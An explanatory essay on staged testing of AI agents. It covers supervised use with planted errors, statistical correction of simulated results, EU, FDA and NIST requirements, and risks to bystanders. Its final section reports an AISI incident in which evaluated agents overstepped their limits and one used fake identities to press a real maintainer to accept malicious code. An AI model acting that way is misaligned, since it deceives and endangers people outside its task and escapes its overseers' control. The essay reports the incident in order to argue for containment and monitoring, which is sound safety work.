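Supervised use can supply them. The agent now serves real customers, but an employee approves every refund before it goes through. The shop should count all the errors in what the agent proposes, including those the employee corrects, because no employee will be there to correct them later. It also has to find out how many errors employees miss, which it can do by planting known mistakes in the queue and blocking them from taking effect. Suppose employees catch nine serious errors in 10,000 conversations, which looks just good enough, but catch only 30 of 50 planted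 mistakes. The agent has probably made about 9 / 0.6 = 15 serious errors, or 1.5 per 1,000, and should not go further. If employees catch hardly any planted mistakes, the shop has to fix the supervision before it can judge the agent.

In a limited release, the agent acts alone for a small random share of customers, and the rest are the control group. Refunds are capped and can be reversed. The shop should withdraw the agent if serious errors exceed the limit, or if its customers do worse than the control group on an important outcome, such as having to contact the shop again within a month. High ratings shouldn't override either result, as the GPT-4o update showed.

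The shop monitors the agent for as long as it is in use. Complaints come only from customers who notice a mistake, so the shop also needs to review a random sample of conversations. Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the agent off. The agent should return to an earlier stage of testing when it gets a new underlying model, a new tool or a new group of customers, because the old results describe a different situation.

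The reasons for this order are cost and people's exposure to risk, and they allow exceptions. A few conversations with people before the wide simulation can show developers what to simulate. An agent that recommends films could go from a short simulation straight to a limited release, since a bad recommendation does little harm. The main objection to the full series is that developers may replace the model before the testing ends. Small human checks that developers can repeat for each version are therefore more useful than one large study, and statistical methods can help developers learn more from them.

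### Correcting many simulated results with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of real measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. Their confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are, and become narrower as the predictions improve. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the method to surveys in which language models simulate the answers. For simulated customers, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the formula is

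corrected estimate = simulated average over many tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) over the tasks done both ways

Suppose the agent succeeds in 77.8% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. On 150 other tasks from the same pool, it succeeds in 77% with simulated customers and 63% with people. The simulator is 14 points too optimistic on those tasks, so the corrected estimate is

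77.8 + (63 − 77) = 63.8%

How precise this is depends on q, the share of the 150 tasks on which the person and the simulated customer got different results. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.778 × 0.222 / 1,000 + (q − 0.14²) / 150)

The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the simulated average, and the second is the uncertainty in the correction. If the person and the simulator disagree on 16% of tasks, the margin is about 6.5 points, narrower than the 7.7 points from the 150 human results alone. If they disagree on 32%, the margin is about 9.1 points, wider than it would be without the simulator.

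The average gap is 14 points in both cases. The method removes a steady bias easily, but a simulator that is wrong about *which* tasks succeed adds noise. In this example, the simulator stops helping once the disagreement passes about 23%.

A developer can limit the damage by giving the simulator less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version that multiplies every simulated result by a number λ:

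corrected estimate = λ × simulated average + average of (human result − λ × simulated result)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulator. With a suitable λ, the estimate is no more uncertain than one based on the human results alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ automatically.

| Person and simulator disagree on | Margin, human results alone | Margin, λ = 1 | Margin, best λ |
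|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of tasks | 7.7 points | 6.5 points | 6.1 points (λ = 0.66) |
| 32% of tasks | 7.7 points | 9.1 points | 7.5 points (λ = 0.27) |

Without the simulator, a margin of 6.5 points would take about 210 human conversations, so the 1,000 simulated ones replace only about 60. Running 10,000 simulated tasks would reduce the margin only to about 6.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 150 conversations with people. The shop can't yet move on to supervised use, because its estimate of 63.8% is above the required 60% but the interval reaches down to about 57%. It needs to test with more people or improve the agent.

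The correction is valid only if the 150 tasks are a random sample from the same pool as the 1,000. If people attempt only the hardest tasks, or if the developer adjusts the simulator until it matches those 150 results, the measured gap won't apply to the rest. The correction is also an average, so it would hide a difference between groups of customers like the one Seshadri and colleagues found. A group that supplies a fifth of the data would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so a shop that wants to know how each group fares has to recruit enough people from each. The corrected figure still estimates how the agent would perform with recruited people, not with real customers.

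### What official bodies require or propose

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 set the terms for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a trial scheme that an authority supervises. An AI agent that handles a shop's returns would probably not be high-risk, but software that screens job applicants would be.

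Article 60 first covered only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, extended it to AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices. A new Article 60a allows member states to permit similar tests for other products, such as aircraft and machinery. A state that does so must first adopt a framework that includes a mandatory testing plan, and notify the European Commission. The regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It did not postpone Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

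According to a summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, obtain approval and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. Under the European Union's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), participants must freely agree beforehand, and the developer must date and document their consent. The developer must tell them the purpose and conditions of the test, how long it will last, that they may withdraw, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded.

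The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects many medical device makers to run a test much like the second stage above. Its nonbinding 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that people who resemble the intended users try the finished design in realistic conditions and carry out every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA suggests testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and wants the maker to investigate the cause of each dangerous mistake.

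Fifteen participants are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they can expose common mistakes. If 10% of users would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a mistake that 1% of users would make, the chance is only 14%. A test in which nobody makes a mistake is therefore good evidence that confusion isn't widespread, but it does little to rule out rare accidents.

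The ARIA programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures AI applications but does not decide whether developers may release them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot in which NIST tested seven applications from five organisations. It tested them at three levels: with fixed prompts, with people trying to make the applications break their rules, and in *field testing*, which NIST defines as regular use by people in "pseudo-real world conditions". Field testers planned a meal or a trip to suit their own preferences, or asked about a TV series without wanting spoilers. They chatted for as long as they liked, then answered a questionnaire with questions such as how likely they were to take the trip.

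NIST's (2025) report on the pilot gives example results for three applications, scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The table shows average scores across the five questions that NIST's annotators answered about both kinds of conversation.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Field testing |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| TV information without spoilers | 2.3 | 2.9 |
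| Meal planner | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer than it did with people, and the meal planner look much riskier. This may be because the meal planner's prompts focused on difficult requests, such as burgers for someone with coeliac disease, or "the more raw, the better". The scores have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so they only illustrate what can happen with fixed prompts. NIST's way of combining the levels is a useful model for a stopping rule. In all three examples, an application's overall score equals its worst score at any level, so a good result with fixed prompts can't offset a bad one with people. NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations on 18 September 2026.

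### People who never agreed to take part

Consent protects participants, but an agent can also harm people outside the study. The European Union's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* requires consent from each "subject", meaning a person who participates in the test. On an ordinary reading, that leaves out a cyclist next to a test car, or a stranger whose order the returns agent cancels by mistake. *Recital 141*, reproduced by the European Commission, explains the Act's rules for real-world tests and lists consent as only one of the safeguards that such tests need.

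Outsiders can be at risk even when a test has no human participants. *Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models, with 122 runs in which agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

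This evaluation would belong to the first of the stages described earlier, simulation, which is supposed to be harmless but is so only if the agent can't reach anyone outside it. Nobody had planned to involve the maintainer, so a consent form would not have helped them.

The incident doesn't show how often agents behave like this. AISI stresses that it saw few events, under conditions that don't match public use, and that it can't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes overstepped even with the instructions they needed, so correcting the mistake would not have prevented every case.

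The main protection for outsiders is to limit in advance what the agent can reach. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and will require a reason to grant it. It also plans to check that each task can be solved as intended. In the shop's simulations, the agent's emails should go to inboxes that the shop controls, and its refunds should go to a copy of the payment system. Once the agent serves real customers, an employee can approve any message to someone other than the customer. These limits make a test less realistic, and an agent may behave differently when it gets full access, which is another reason to widen access gradually.

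A stopping rule also works only if someone is monitoring the test. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged the behaviour sooner, and AISI is introducing it.

Some tests have to involve bystanders. Self-driving cars must eventually be tested among people, and developers can't ask every pedestrian for consent. Bystanders can't withdraw and may gain nothing, so a reasonable standard is that a test should put them in no more danger than the activity it replaces, such as ordinary driving on the same road. Developers can't be certain of meeting this standard before they test, but they can use evidence from the earlier stages and begin with low speeds and a trained safety driver. This caution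 may delay technology that could save lives. But the people who would benefit later are not necessarily the ones who bear the risk now, so an authority that answers to the public should make the decision, not the developer alone.

Developers should also plan how to find and inform anyone the agent affects. After the July incident, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.
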